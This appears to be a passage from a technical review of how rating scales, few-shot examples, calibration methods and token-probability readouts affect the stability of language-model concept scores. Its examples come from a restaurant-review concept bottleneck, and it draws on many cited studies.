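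Models gave the same score less often when the scale was reversed than when the normal scale was repeated in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and benchmark, and the drop was more than 2 percentage points in 30 of them. On a set of news summaries, agreement fell from 97.7% to 80.8% for Gemma 4 31B and from 86.2% to 81.9% for GPT-5.4. Gemma's drop was about four times as large, which a comparison of only the reversed runs would miss because the two models' agreement there was similar.

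For most of the models, the effects on the summaries' scores were largest for coherence and relevance and smallest for consistency with the source text. Kim and colleagues suggest that scores are more stable for criteria the model can check against a text, although their results for safety and reasoning don't fit this pattern well. If they are right, reversing the scale should change scores for "mentions a wait" less than scores for "is well written".

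Averaging the score from the normal run with the converted score from the reversed run raised item-level agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 cases. The gains were small, between 0.003 and 0.040 on a rank correlation that was mostly between 0.3 and 0.4. Reversal may not explain all of the gain, because the average was compared with a single normal run, and averaging any two runs removes some noise.

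Wang and colleagues reversed the numbers in a five-level sentiment task with 200 film reviews and ten commercial and open models. This changed between 8.5% of the labels (GPT-5.4) and 19.5% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick). They also ran an identical prompt twice at a temperature of 0.7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed none of its labels between identical runs but 10.5% after the reversal, a clear effect of the numbering. DeepSeek V4 Pro changed 16% between identical runs and 21% after the reversal, a difference that could be due to chance. For six of the ten models, the reversal changed clearly more labels than repeating the identical prompt did.

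The number of answer options mattered more than most of the other factors tested. On Qwen3-8B, merging five classes into three reduced the share of labels that changed when the option order was reversed by 16.3 points and raised accuracy by 25.0 points. Some of the accuracy gain comes from having fewer wrong options to choose from. But for a concept that doesn't need fine gradations, three options are likely to give more stable labels than five.

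### Examples and the rate of "present" answers

A few-shot prompt shows the model some solved cases before the new text. If the concept is slow service, these might be four short reviews, each followed by "present" or "absent". The choice of reviews, the number with each answer and their order can all change how often the model answers "present".

Zhao and colleagues described two ways the examples in a prompt biased GPT-3's answers. Majority-label bias is a tendency to repeat the answer most common among the examples, and recency bias is a tendency to repeat the answers nearest the end of the prompt. Recency bias outweighed majority-label bias in one prompt for film reviews, where three positive examples came before a single negative one. The smallest GPT-3 model they tested labeled nearly 90% of the reviews negative, although half were positive.

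The model also copied answers from the examples when the task had no fixed list of classes. On factual questions with four examples, 50.2% of its answers repeated one from the examples, although only 24.7% should have. It overused the first example's answer by 8.5 percentage points and the last example's by 16.1.

In a 2021 study, changing only the order of the examples could move accuracy on film reviews from 54.3% to 93.4%. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2022), by Yao Lu and colleagues, is about the same problem.

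Showing equal numbers of examples for each answer protects against majority-label bias but not against recency bias. Tan and colleagues' prompt for ChatGPT, for instance, showed one example each of "positive", "negative" and "unknown", so recency bias could still favor whichever came last. Equal numbers can also misrepresent how common each answer is. If 5% of restaurant reviews complain about slow service, a prompt in which half the examples complain may encourage too many "present" answers. Matching the true rate would take 19 examples without a complaint for each one with a complaint, and majority-label bias might then make the model miss real complaints. Comparing the model's answers with human labels for a sample of reviews would show which error a given prompt causes.

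Current models are still sensitive to the order of examples, though the newer figures should be interpreted with care. Wang and colleagues gave ten models 25 examples, five for each level of sentiment, in four orders: original, random, negative to positive, and positive to negative. The share of reviews whose label changed at least once ranged from 10.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 33.0% for Llama 4 Maverick. Moving some or all of the examples after the review changed the labels of between 13.5% and 61.5% of reviews. The highest share was for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose accuracy fell by 26 points when all the examples came after the review.

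These percentages are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary bottleneck, because few people would sort 25 examples by class and because a label counts as changed if any one of several prompts changes it. Wang and colleagues also didn't repeat identical prompts for comparison in this part, because they assume that greedy decoding gives the same answer every time. Kim and colleagues repeated identical prompts at temperature zero, and for one model and benchmark only 64.3% of the scores agreed. Some of the changes that Wang and colleagues attribute to order may therefore be ordinary variation between runs. They also counted changes without reporting their direction, so we can't tell whether recency bias persists.

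Examples may be less necessary than they used to be. One example raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on film reviews from 71.6% to 93.3%. But Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B was 7.1 points more accurate with no examples than with five per class, averaged over five datasets. Leaving out the examples also removes any effect of their order, but it made the labels 6.9 points more sensitive to a reversed numbering, perhaps because the examples had helped show which number meant what.

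### Dividing out the bias

Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration. They replaced the text to be classified with a content-free input such as "N/A" and kept the rest of the prompt. A model without bias should then be undecided between "positive" and "negative", but with one two-example prompt GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%. The correction divides each answer's probability by the probability that it had for the content-free input, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

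corrected(y) = [p(y) / p_blank(y)] / Σ_j [p(j) / p_blank(j)]

Suppose that a few-shot prompt leads the model to give "yes" 0.7 and "no" 0.3 for a blank text, and "yes" 0.6 and "no" 0.4 for a real review. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for the blank text gives 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.86 for "yes" and 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33 for "no", so the corrected score is 0.86 / (0.86 + 1.33) = 0.39. The correction changes the more likely answer from "yes" to "no".

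Zhao and colleagues calculated the correction from probabilities averaged over three content-free inputs, including an empty string. The correction raised GPT-3's accuracy by up to 30 percentage points on some tasks, and usually made accuracy vary less between sets of examples. It did not help where GPT-3 was already accurate. With eight examples, the largest model scored 95.6% on film reviews without the correction and 95.3% with it.

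However, contextual calibration assumes that a blank text favors neither answer, which is false for many concepts in a bottleneck. A blank review contains no complaint about slow service, so a good model should confidently answer "no". If the model gives "yes" a probability of only 0.02 for the blank text, the correction treats this as a bias against "yes". A real review with a probability of 0.10 would then get a corrected score of 0.84. The method suits a choice such as positive or negative, but it could seriously distort scores for questions about whether something is present.

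Later methods change the content-free input. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) replaces "N/A" with words drawn at random from the dataset and averages over several such texts:

p_blank(y) = (1/M) Σ_j p(y | random text j)

These texts resemble the real ones in vocabulary, but a random mix of restaurant words rarely forms a complaint, so the right answer for slow service would usually still be "no". *Batch Calibration* (2023) identifies another failure, in tasks that compare two texts. If "N/A" replaces both, the model may favor "entailment", the answer that one text follows from the other, because the two match.

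Labels of several tokens are also a problem. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the original method corrects only the first token of a label. For "not mentioned", that token might be "not", which could also begin "not applicable". The paper proposes a correction that covers the whole label.

On Qwen3-8B, Wang and colleagues found that contextual calibration lowered accuracy by 2.9 points and added 3.3 points to the share of labels that changed when the numbering was reversed. They tested only one small model, and Zhao and colleagues designed the method mainly to correct the bias that examples introduce, so reversing the numbering isn't an entirely fair test of it. Still, the large gains on GPT-3 are a poor guide to how the correction would affect a current scoring model.

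### Better accuracy with shifted scores

Good examples can teach a model a concept such as slow service and still push all its scores up or down. This shift doesn't reduce accuracy if the cut-off moves with it, because accuracy depends on which texts fall on each side of the cut-off. In one of Zhao and colleagues' prompts, GPT-3 gave "positive" too much probability throughout but still separated the reviews well, since moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.68 brought the accuracy to 94%.

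The same can happen with ratings. Suppose a scoring model rates slow service in four reviews as 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale. After someone adds examples to the prompt that are all rated 4 or 5, the model gives 2, 3, 4 and 5. The ranking is unchanged, but every score has risen by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the restaurant example from the first section, a rise of that size would make slow service the largest contribution without changing the label.

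A label predictor trained on the shifted scores would correct for the shift through its intercept. It can't correct for a shift caused by changing the examples after training, even if the new examples make the scoring model better at ranking the reviews.

There is little direct evidence of this kind of anchoring in concept scores. In the closest study, *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, changing the score attached to a reference answer shifted the scores that models gave to other answers. The paper still recommends including a reference answer with full marks, because this improved accuracy. One can check for anchoring in a bottleneck by scoring the same reviews with two sets of examples, one with mostly low ratings and one with mostly high ratings, and comparing the average scores and the rankings separately.

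## The rating scale

A prompt can ask about slow service on many scales. A yes/no question asks whether the review complains about the wait. An ordinal scale offers a few ordered levels, such as the whole numbers from 1 to 5, while a continuous scale accepts any number in a range, such as 3.7 between 0 and 10. Either kind can be signed, which means that it runs from a negative number to a positive one with 0 in the middle. The bottleneck needs scores between 0 and 1, so the program normalizes each answer:

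z = (r − a) / (b − a)

Here r is the raw rating, a is the lowest value on the scale and b is the highest. A rating of 4 becomes 0.75 on a scale from 1 to 5, 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 5, and 0.9 on a scale from −5 to 5. The formula works only if the model adjusts its rating to the scale, so that a text keeps the same relative position on every scale. If the model tends to write 4 whatever the scale, the concept score will depend on the scale.

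### Sixteen scales for the same texts

In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) tested whether models make this adjustment. They built 16 scales by combining two formats (continuous, or whole numbers only) with four lengths (3, 5, 11 and 21 points), each with or without negative numbers. The signed scales ran from −1 to 1, −2 to 2, −5 to 5 and −10 to 10, and the unsigned ones from 1 to 3, 1 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 20.

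GPT 5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash used every scale to rate the political leaning of 1,700 news sentences, the sentiment of 5,000 film reviews and the toxicity of 5,000 online comments. The task was text annotation without a label predictor.

The comparisons used pairs of scales that differ in only one respect. There are 40 such pairs: 8 differ in format, 24 in length and 8 in sign. For each pair of scales s and t, Jo and colleagues calculated how far the normalized scores moved on average:

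numerical sensitivity = (1/N) Σ_i |z(i,s) − z(i,t)|

They also cut the range from 0 to 1 into thirds, called low, middle and high, and counted the texts that changed category:

semantic sensitivity = (texts in a different third on s and t) / N

The two measures can disagree. A score that moves from 0.32 to 0.35 changes category, while one that moves from 0.70 to 0.95 does not. The numerical measure matters more for a linear label predictor, which uses the score and not the category. These are the averages over all tasks, models and prompts:

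| What changed | Average shift in the score | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Number of points | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Sign | 0.085 | 20.3% |

In the restaurant example, raising the slow-service score by 0.10 would lower the logit by 0.3 and make slow service count as much as the food.

Sensitivity varied widely by task. Depending on what changed, 29% to 40% of the toxicity scores moved to another category, compared with 13% to 15% for political leaning and 8% to 10% for sentiment. The choice of model mattered much less, explaining only 2.6% of the variation in numerical sensitivity. Gemini was the least sensitive of the five models and Qwen the most.

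Jo and colleagues also tested a detailed rubric, reasoning that it should reduce the sensitivity if vague criteria were the cause. For toxicity, the model rated insults, threats, profanity and other aspects separately before giving a final score. The average shifts with and without the rubric differed by no more than 0.007. This suggests that the problem lies in turning a judgment into a number, and that a better definition of the concept won't fix it.

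For the three open models, going from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest reduced the average shift slightly, by 0.006 to 0.016. The share of texts that changed category fell by 1.1 percentage points for changes of format and 2.6 points for changes of sign. It did not fall for changes of length, and for Qwen it rose from 19.1% to 22.0%.

Some of the sensitivity to scale length comes from the verbal labels on the ordinal scales, which changed with the number of points. The three-point sentiment scale ran from "negative" to "positive", and the five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". A moderately negative review therefore belongs at 0 on the three-point scale and at 0.25 on the five-point scale, so a model that followed the labels perfectly would still change its score. This may partly explain why changing the length moved scores by 0.128 on ordinal scales but only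 0.068 on continuous ones. It can't explain the toxicity results, because both toxicity scales ran from "not toxic" to "extremely toxic".

### How much is rounding, and how much is chance?

Moving from a continuous scale to an ordinal one forces the model to round. Suppose that the continuous scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the model rounds each to the nearest permitted value. With K points, neighboring values are 1/(K − 1) apart, and a score is on average a quarter of that distance from the nearest one:

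average shift from rounding = 1 / (4(K − 1))

Rounding can also change a score's category. On a three-point scale, continuous scores between 0.25 and 0.33 are in the low third but round to 0.5, as do scores between 0.67 and 0.75, which are in the top third. These two bands contain a sixth of the scores. The table compares this simple model with what Jo and colleagues observed when they changed only the format.

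| Scale | Shift from rounding alone | Observed shift | Category changes from rounding alone | Observed category changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.125 | 0.146 | 16.7% | 18–20% |
| 21 points | 0.0125 | 0.078 | 1.7% | 18–20% |

On a three-point scale, rounding alone would move the scores of a model with perfectly stable judgments nearly as much as the real models' scores moved. On a 21-point scale, rounding accounts for only about a sixth of the shift and hardly any of the category changes. Real scores aren't spread evenly. The models put 44% to 67% of the news sentences in the middle third, and rounding doesn't move a score that is already at 0.5. So 0.125 is a reference point for comparison, not an estimate of how much rounding took place.

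Scores also changed in comparisons that involve no forced rounding. They moved by 0.085 on average between two scales that differ only in sign and have the same number of points. Between two continuous scales of different lengths, both of which permit decimals, 14.9% of texts changed category.

Chance could explain part of what remains. The open models ran at a temperature of 1.0 and the two commercial models at their providers' default settings, so a second run on the same scale would also have changed some scores. Jo and colleagues don't report a repeat run in the main results or the appendices. Their confidence intervals are very narrow, but the intervals reflect the choice of texts, not the variation between runs.

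If each score contains independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, two runs on the same scale differ by an average of 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ. By this rough calculation, a σ of 0.069 would produce the entire 0.078 difference observed on the 21-point scale. That σ is about 1.4 points on a scale from 0 to 20, which is not implausible. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), simply rerunning a model that judges chatbot answers changed the outcome for 21.2% of prompts, although the total score moved by only about a point. That is a different task, so the figure can't be subtracted from the 20% here.

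The direction of the changes helps to show whether they come from random noise or from the scale. Random noise pushes some scores up and others down, so it has little effect on the average over thousands of texts. In the essay-grading experiments of *LLM Judges as Raters*, for instance, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 moved each model's average by no more than 9 points out of 1,000. A large shift of the whole distribution, like the one in the toxicity results, must come from the scale.

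### Zero on a signed scale

The same models scored the same online comments for toxicity on continuous unsigned and continuous signed scales. Between 12% and 22% of the comments scored in the highest third of the unsigned scales, compared with between 47% and 52% for the signed scales.

Jo and colleagues suggest that the models treated 0 as "not toxic" even when the scale continued below it. Toxicity runs from absent to strong, with no opposite for the negative numbers to describe. Sentiment and political leaning have two opposite ends, so a 0 in the middle makes sense for them. The toxicity prompt told the models to give the lowest score to a text with no toxicity, but this evidently didn't prevent the problem. Toxicity was the only concept without an opposite in the experiment, so another feature of the task may have contributed.

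People make a similar adjustment. Jo and colleagues describe a 1991 survey experiment in which Norbert Schwarz and colleagues gave the ends of a scale the same verbal labels but numbered it either 0 to 10 or −5 to +5. Respondents chose the lower half less often when it contained negative numbers, because they took the low end to mean the opposite of the quality and not just its absence. In a 2007 experiment by Roger Tourangeau and colleagues, numbering a seven-point scale from −3 to +3 instead of 1 to 7 also moved answers toward the positive end.

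The distortion has a simple form if a model uses only the upper half of the signed scale:

signed score = 0.5 + (unsigned score) / 2

An absent concept then gets 0.5 instead of 0, and any score above one third on the unsigned scale moves into the highest third. For example, a restaurant review might praise the food and not mention the wait. With a food score of 0.9 and a slow-service score of 0, the logit in the earlier example would be 2.3 and the probability of a positive label 0.91. If the slow-service question uses a scale from −5 to 5 and the model answers 0, the normalized score is 0.5, the logit falls to 0.8 and the probability to 0.69. The explanation would also list a sizable contribution from slow service, which the review doesn't mention. As with the shifts caused by new examples, the label predictor could compensate only if it had been trained on the signed scores.

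Toxicity doesn't seem especially hard to score consistently when every scale starts at zero. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models rate the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, with decimals allowed on all three scales. They measured agreement between the scales with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if each text always gets the same normalized score and falls if the scores shift or change order. The average agreement was 0.949 on a set of toxic and harmless statements and 0.740 on open-ended chatbot answers, where the small model Mistral 7B reached only 0.479. The models ran at a temperature of 1, so some of the disagreement on chatbot answers is probably noise. Noise can't explain the high agreement on toxicity, which supports the idea that negative numbers caused much of the trouble in the other experiment.

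An unsigned scale with its lowest point defined as "absent" is therefore safer for concepts such as slow service. Alternatively, the model can choose between words, as in Ludan and colleagues' system, and the program can convert its choice to a number.

### Favored numbers

Models don't use all the numbers on a scale equally often. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked five open models to rate political texts from 1 to 9 and found heaping, a concentration of answers on a few values. When Llama 3.3 70B rated the negativity of campaign advertisements, most of its answers were 1 or 8. On a scale from 0 to 100, models tend to choose multiples of 5 or 10.

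The cause may be that round numbers are far more common in the text that models learn from. Licht and colleagues note that "25 percent" appears about 5 million times in one large training collection, while "24 percent" and "26 percent" each appear about 1 million times.

Heaping distorts the distances between scores more than their order. Licht and colleagues compared the models' scores with reference scores calculated from people's judgments of which of two texts was more negative, fearful or opinionated. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which depends only on order, and by root mean squared error (RMSE), which measures how far the scores are from the reference. On the campaign advertisements, without examples in the prompt, Qwen 2.5 72B had a rank correlation of 0.91 and an RMSE of 0.13. Llama 3.3 70B had nearly the same rank correlation, 0.89, but an RMSE of 0.29. These scores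 were already averages weighted by the probabilities of the nine answers. This weighting smooths out heaps for some models, but it did little for Llama because Llama gave such high probability to the numbers it used most.

Llama's scores would work nearly as well for someone who only wants to sort texts. A linear label predictor, however, adds up weighted scores, so the distances between them matter. If a mild complaint and a furious one both get an 8, they contribute equally to the prediction. Two similar complaints on either side of a gap in the scores might get a 3 and an 8. Their normalized scores then differ by 0.625, which changes the logit by almost 1.9 at a weight of −3.

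*The signal is the ceiling* (2026), which builds on this work, concludes that the scale itself introduces measurement error because models don't use the numbers as human raters do. Heaping can also make scores depend on the scale, since a model may favor the same number after the scale changes, even though that number now has a different relative position.

### Thirteen scales, including some very odd ones

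Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, demonstrated this with scales that nobody would normally choose. GPT-5-mini answered questions from several benchmarks and then graded its own answers on 13 scales. Some were ordinary, such as 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, and others were deliberately strange, such as 0.74 to 1.48 or −3.7 to 8.9. Kim and colleagues converted all the scores to a range from 0 to 100 and counted how many differed from the score on a scale from 0 to 5 by more than 10 points:

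disagreement = (answers with |score − score on 0 to 5| > 10) / (all answers)

Across six benchmarks and the 12 other scales, 14.2% of the scores moved by more than 10 points, and 5.7% moved by more than 20. The scale from 0.74 to 1.48 had the largest share of scores that moved by more than 10 points, at 24.0%.

They then added two benchmarks and divided all eight into two groups. In tasks that call for judgment, such as grading an essay, 19.9% of scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 11.8% in tasks with a checkable answer, such as mathematics. This would suggest that a judgment such as "is well written" is more sensitive to the scale than a checkable concept such as "mentions a wait".

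But the difference depends heavily on how one benchmark, IFEval, is classified. Kim and colleagues count it as a judgment task, although it tests whether an answer obeys explicit instructions, which is fairly easy to check. It was also the most sensitive of the eight benchmarks, at 26.0%. Moving it to the other group changes the averages to 17.9% and 14.6%, which shrinks the gap from about 8 points to about 3.

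These experiments ran at temperature zero, again with no reported repeat on the same scale. The results for the ordinary scales hint at a fair amount of background variation. On IFEval, results from the 0 to 10, 0 to 50, 0 to 100 and 0 to 1000 scales each disagreed with those from the 0 to 5 scale on 20.0% to 24.2% of answers. On the mathematics problems in MATH-500, they disagreed on 4.8% to 5.8%. If scale length were responsible, we would expect much more disagreement for the 0 to 1000 scale than for the 0 to 10 scale. The pattern looks more like a base rate for each benchmark, either from run-to-run variation or because the 0 to 5 scale is unusual.

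Scores also shift between ordinary scales. On the writing benchmark, the average fell from 89.9 to 84.5 when the scale changed from 0–5 to 0–10, possibly because an essay good enough for 5 out of 5 often gets only 9 out of 10.

The most extreme results came from scales with an awkward maximum. Kim and colleagues compared these with a scale from 0 to 100. On a scale from 6.0 to 7.0, 16.0% of scores moved by more than 10 points. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, which is just as wide, 81.5% did. The model gave a 7.0 in 58.5% of cases and seldom used the true maximum. A 7.0 looks like a top mark, but it normalizes to 0.8:

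(7.0 − 6.2) / (7.2 − 6.2) = 0.8

A maximum with decimals isn't always a problem. On a scale from 1.3 to 2.04, the model often wrote 2.0, but this normalizes to 0.95, so only 12.1% of scores moved by more than 10 points. On a scale from 3.7 to 4.7, the model most often wrote 4.6, and 59.2% of scores moved by more than 10 points. That percentage is somewhat unreliable, because 4.6 is exactly 10 points below the maximum after normalization, and whether it counts as "more than 10" depends on how a computer rounds decimals.

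Kim and colleagues tried two remedies. One listed the permitted scores in the prompt, such as 6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2. The other told the model to give the maximum to a perfect answer and the minimum to a completely wrong one. The table shows the percentage of scores on the 6.2–7.2 scale that differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0–5 scale.

| Benchmark | Range only | List of permitted scores | Maximum and minimum explained |
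|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 64.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 93.7% | 81.1% | 28.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 92.9% | 83.4% | 54.3% |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 97.1% | 93.7% | 71.6% |

Explaining what the ends of the scale mean nearly solves the problem for mathematics, where an answer can be completely correct. It helps much less with open-ended requests, where it may also have made the model grade more strictly, because few open-ended answers are perfect. For a concept question about waiting, the prompt could explain that 0 means no complaint about the wait and 5 means that the wait ruined the visit. This adds one sentence to the prompt and seems worth including, although the evidence for it comes mainly from scales that a sensible designer would avoid anyway.

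Stronger models' scores generally changed less on the strange scales. When the scale changed from 0 to 5 to 0.74 to 1.48, 12.7% of GPT-5.4's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. Larger models weren't always more stable, as the figure was 94.0% for Llama 3.1 70B but 15.7% for Qwen3 8B. Anyone using a small open model to save money should therefore test that particular model.

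In another test, GPT-5-mini graded eight models' answers to two benchmarks on six scales, and the models' ranking on each benchmark was the same on every scale. This is reassuring for comparing models by their average scores, but not for building a concept bottleneck, which uses the individual scores.

### Is there a best number of points?

Survey researchers have studied rating scales for decades without settling which kind is most reliable. According to the review by Jo and colleagues, some studies find that more points make ratings more consistent, while others find that very fine scales make them less consistent. Neither continuous nor ordinal scales have proved consistently more reliable.

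Li and colleagues recommend a scale from 0 to 5 for language models. Twelve graduate students and six models rated 150 items on each of three scales. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.840 on the 0 to 100 scale and 0.805 on the 0 to 10 scale.

This is weak evidence for a general rule. The human ratings changed with the scale too, and much of the drop on the scale from 0 to 10 seems to come from the six male students, who agreed with one another less on that scale (0.836) than on the other two (about 0.90). The six women's agreement stayed above 0.91 on all three. Li and colleagues also repeated the comparison for Llama and Gemini at four temperatures and concluded that the order of the scales was fairly stable, but the scale from 0 to 5 ranked first without a tie in only five of the eight cases. Gemini's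 agreement with the students on the scale from 0 to 100 varied from 0.704 to 0.784 across temperatures, a wider range than the gaps between the three scales in the main results.

The best scale length may depend on what the scores are for. In experiments by Jo and colleagues, three-point ordinal scales gave the lowest rank correlations with human sentiment ratings (0.87 to 0.90, compared with up to 0.95 on other scales), presumably because so many reviews tied. But for sorting news into left, center and right, the three-point ordinal scale did best and the 21-point one did worst. A three-point scale suits that task because it has three categories. The task's labels also described the news outlet rather than the sentence.

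### Yes/no or graded

A graded answer can distinguish a brief grumble about the wait from a furious complaint, whereas a yes/no answer treats them the same. But a graded scale also gives the model more boundaries to place. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes this with a model from psychological testing. The scoring model forms an impression of strength θ, and each rating k has a threshold β_k:

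P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β_k)))

The chance of a rating of at least k is one half when θ = β_k, and α controls how sharply it rises as θ moves above that point. A five-point scale has four such thresholds, while a yes/no question has one. A small change to the prompt can change the answer for a review near any threshold.

More thresholds don't necessarily make scores less stable, because crossing each one changes the score less. Suppose the strength of complaints is spread evenly from absent to extreme, and a new wording raises the model's estimate for every review by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a yes/no question, 2% of the scores change, each by 1. With five points, 8% change by 0.25, and with 11 points, 20% change by 0.1. The average change is 0.02 in every case. But if the concept has a weight of −3, each affected review's logit moves by 3 with the yes/no question and by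 only 0.3 with 11 points. For complaints that vary smoothly in strength, a graded scale therefore spreads the same average change over more reviews in smaller steps, which should flip fewer predicted labels.

Many concepts don't vary smoothly. Most restaurant reviews either contain a clear complaint about the service or don't mention it, so few are borderline cases for a yes/no question. Adding levels would mainly require the model to make fine distinctions that the text doesn't support. This fits the finding by Wang and colleagues, mentioned earlier, that labels were more stable with three classes than with five.

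Direct comparisons give mixed results. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) examines models that decide whether a passage is relevant to a web search. The models agreed with human assessors consistently less on graded labels than on yes/no labels, partly because graded labels allow more ways to disagree. The models were also too generous, but less so when the researchers converted graded labels to relevant or not relevant than when the models answered yes or no directly. A graded question may encourage a model to give a low grade to a borderline passage that it would otherwise have called relevant.

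It makes sense to collect graded answers while still deciding what the bottleneck needs, because they can be converted to yes/no answers later, but not the other way around. For slow service, three levels might be enough: no complaint, a passing complaint and a major complaint, scored as 0, 0.5 and 1. A user who sees 0.5 then knows which statement the model chose, whereas a 5 out of 10 could mean a moderate complaint, an unclear review or a number the model tends to give.

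## Written ratings and token probabilities

A scoring model that rates slow service from 1 to 5 gives each rating a probability before it writes one. The program then has to reduce those probabilities to a single concept score. Suppose that, for one review, the ratings from 1 to 5 have probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.10. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is 0.50 if the program uses the most probable rating (3) and 0.59 if it uses the probability-weighted average (3.35). At the weight of −3 from the restaurant example, the higher score lowers the logit by a further 0.26.

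### Four ways to get a score

Most systems use the number the model writes. Greedy decoding takes the most probable rating, 3, which normalizes to (3 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.50. The other four probabilities don't affect the score, which would be the same if 3 had a probability of 1.

The expected value uses the whole distribution, weighting each rating s by its probability:

E = Σ_s p(s) × s

= (0.05 × 1) + (0.10 × 2) + (0.40 × 3) + (0.35 × 4) + (0.10 × 5) = 3.35

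This normalizes to 0.59, because a 4 is much more probable than a 2. G-Eval, a 2023 method for grading generated text with GPT models, uses this weighting. Its developers wanted to get around the limits of whole-number ratings, according to *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (Siledar, Nath and colleagues, 2024).

For a yes/no question, the equivalent is the normalized yes probability, which McInerney and colleagues used for clinical notes:

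score = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

This is the expected value on a scale where "no" is 0 and "yes" is 1, once the program has discarded every other token.

If the service doesn't reveal probabilities, the program can ask the same question n times at a temperature above zero and average the ratings r:

mean = (1/n) Σ_i r_i

The mean of the sampled ratings estimates their expected value. Siledar and colleagues collected about 100 answers per item when they graded summaries of product reviews, and agreement with human ratings generally rose with the number of answers. In the example above, single ratings have a standard deviation of 0.96 points, so the mean of n ratings has a standard error of 0.96/√n points. When the ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard error is 0.08 with 10 answers and 0.02 with 100.

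The temperature also affects the mean. Siledar and colleagues sampled at 0.7, which sharpens the distribution and would shift the mean in the example from 3.35 to 3.40. The difference is small, but a sampled mean can exactly match a token-probability score only if both use the same temperature.

The expected value is much less sensitive to near-ties than the written number. Suppose a small change to the prompt moves 0.03 of the probability from 3 to 4, leaving 0.37 on 3 and 0.38 on 4. The written number changes from 3 to 4, which raises the normalized score from 0.50 to 0.75. The expected value rises only from 3.35 to 3.38, which raises the normalized score by less than 0.01. The same happens when hardware noise changes which of two nearly tied ratings is more likely.

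An expected value of 3 can come from a model that puts all its probability on 3 or from one that puts half on 1 and half on 5. The same probabilities also give the standard deviation, and storing it next to the score distinguishes the two cases.

### Does the average work better than the written number?

The expected value of a rating, calculated from the token probabilities, is usually more accurate than the rating the model writes, but only slightly. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares the two methods for models that grade text. The expected value was more accurate than the rating written under greedy decoding in 92 of 120 cases.

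In *Judging It, Washing It*, Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini rate the emissions targets and progress of 1,416 European companies from 1 to 5, and checked how well the ratings separated the 147 companies on an independent list of climate leaders from the rest. Replacing the written rating with the probability-weighted average raised the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative distributions from 0.39 to 0.44. But the average distance between the groups hardly changed (0.180 and 0.184 on a scale from 0 to 1). The model nearly always put most of its probability on one rating, so most weighted scores were close to whole numbers. The weighting seems to have improved the order of companies with the same written rating without changing their scores much.

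*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison. Models graded chatbot answers in three ways: a written rating from 1 to 10, an expected value on a scale from 0 to 10, and the probability of "yes" when asked whether the answer was good. One set of tests checked whether a model that scored two answers separately gave the higher score to the one that people or GPT-4 preferred. The other measured how well the scores correlated with graded ratings from people or GPT-4. The table gives averages over ten benchmarks for the pairs and up to seven for the correlations.

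| Model | Pairs: written | Pairs: expected value | Pairs: yes probability | Correlation: written | Correlation: expected value | Correlation: yes probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
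| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.52 |

In Girrbach and colleagues' results on pairs, the expected value did better than the written rating for the first three models and worse for all three Qwen models. The yes probability did slightly worse than the written rating for Llama and clearly worse for Selene-1. These results are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that both token-based scores consistently match or beat the written rating, by up to 5 points.

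Much of the gain on pairs comes from breaking ties. In a separate test with a Llama 70B model, the preferred answer got a strictly higher ten-point rating in 61% of pairs and at least an equal one in 88%, so 27% of the pairs were tied. In the comparison above, the researchers broke ties in the written ratings at random, which lowers accuracy. A bottleneck doesn't have to pick a winner between two reviews, so it has less to gain from breaking ties. The correlations are more relevant to a bottleneck, and they were almost the same for the expected value and the written rating with Phi-4, Llama and Selene-1.

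The comparison also changes the prompt along with the readout. The prompt for the written rating asks for detailed feedback first, whereas the other two prompts permit only the answer. The ten-point prompt printed in the appendix asks for a whole number between 1 and 5, then defines ten levels. This may be a misprint, since many of the models' average ratings were well above 5, but if the models received this wording, it could have lowered the written ratings slightly.

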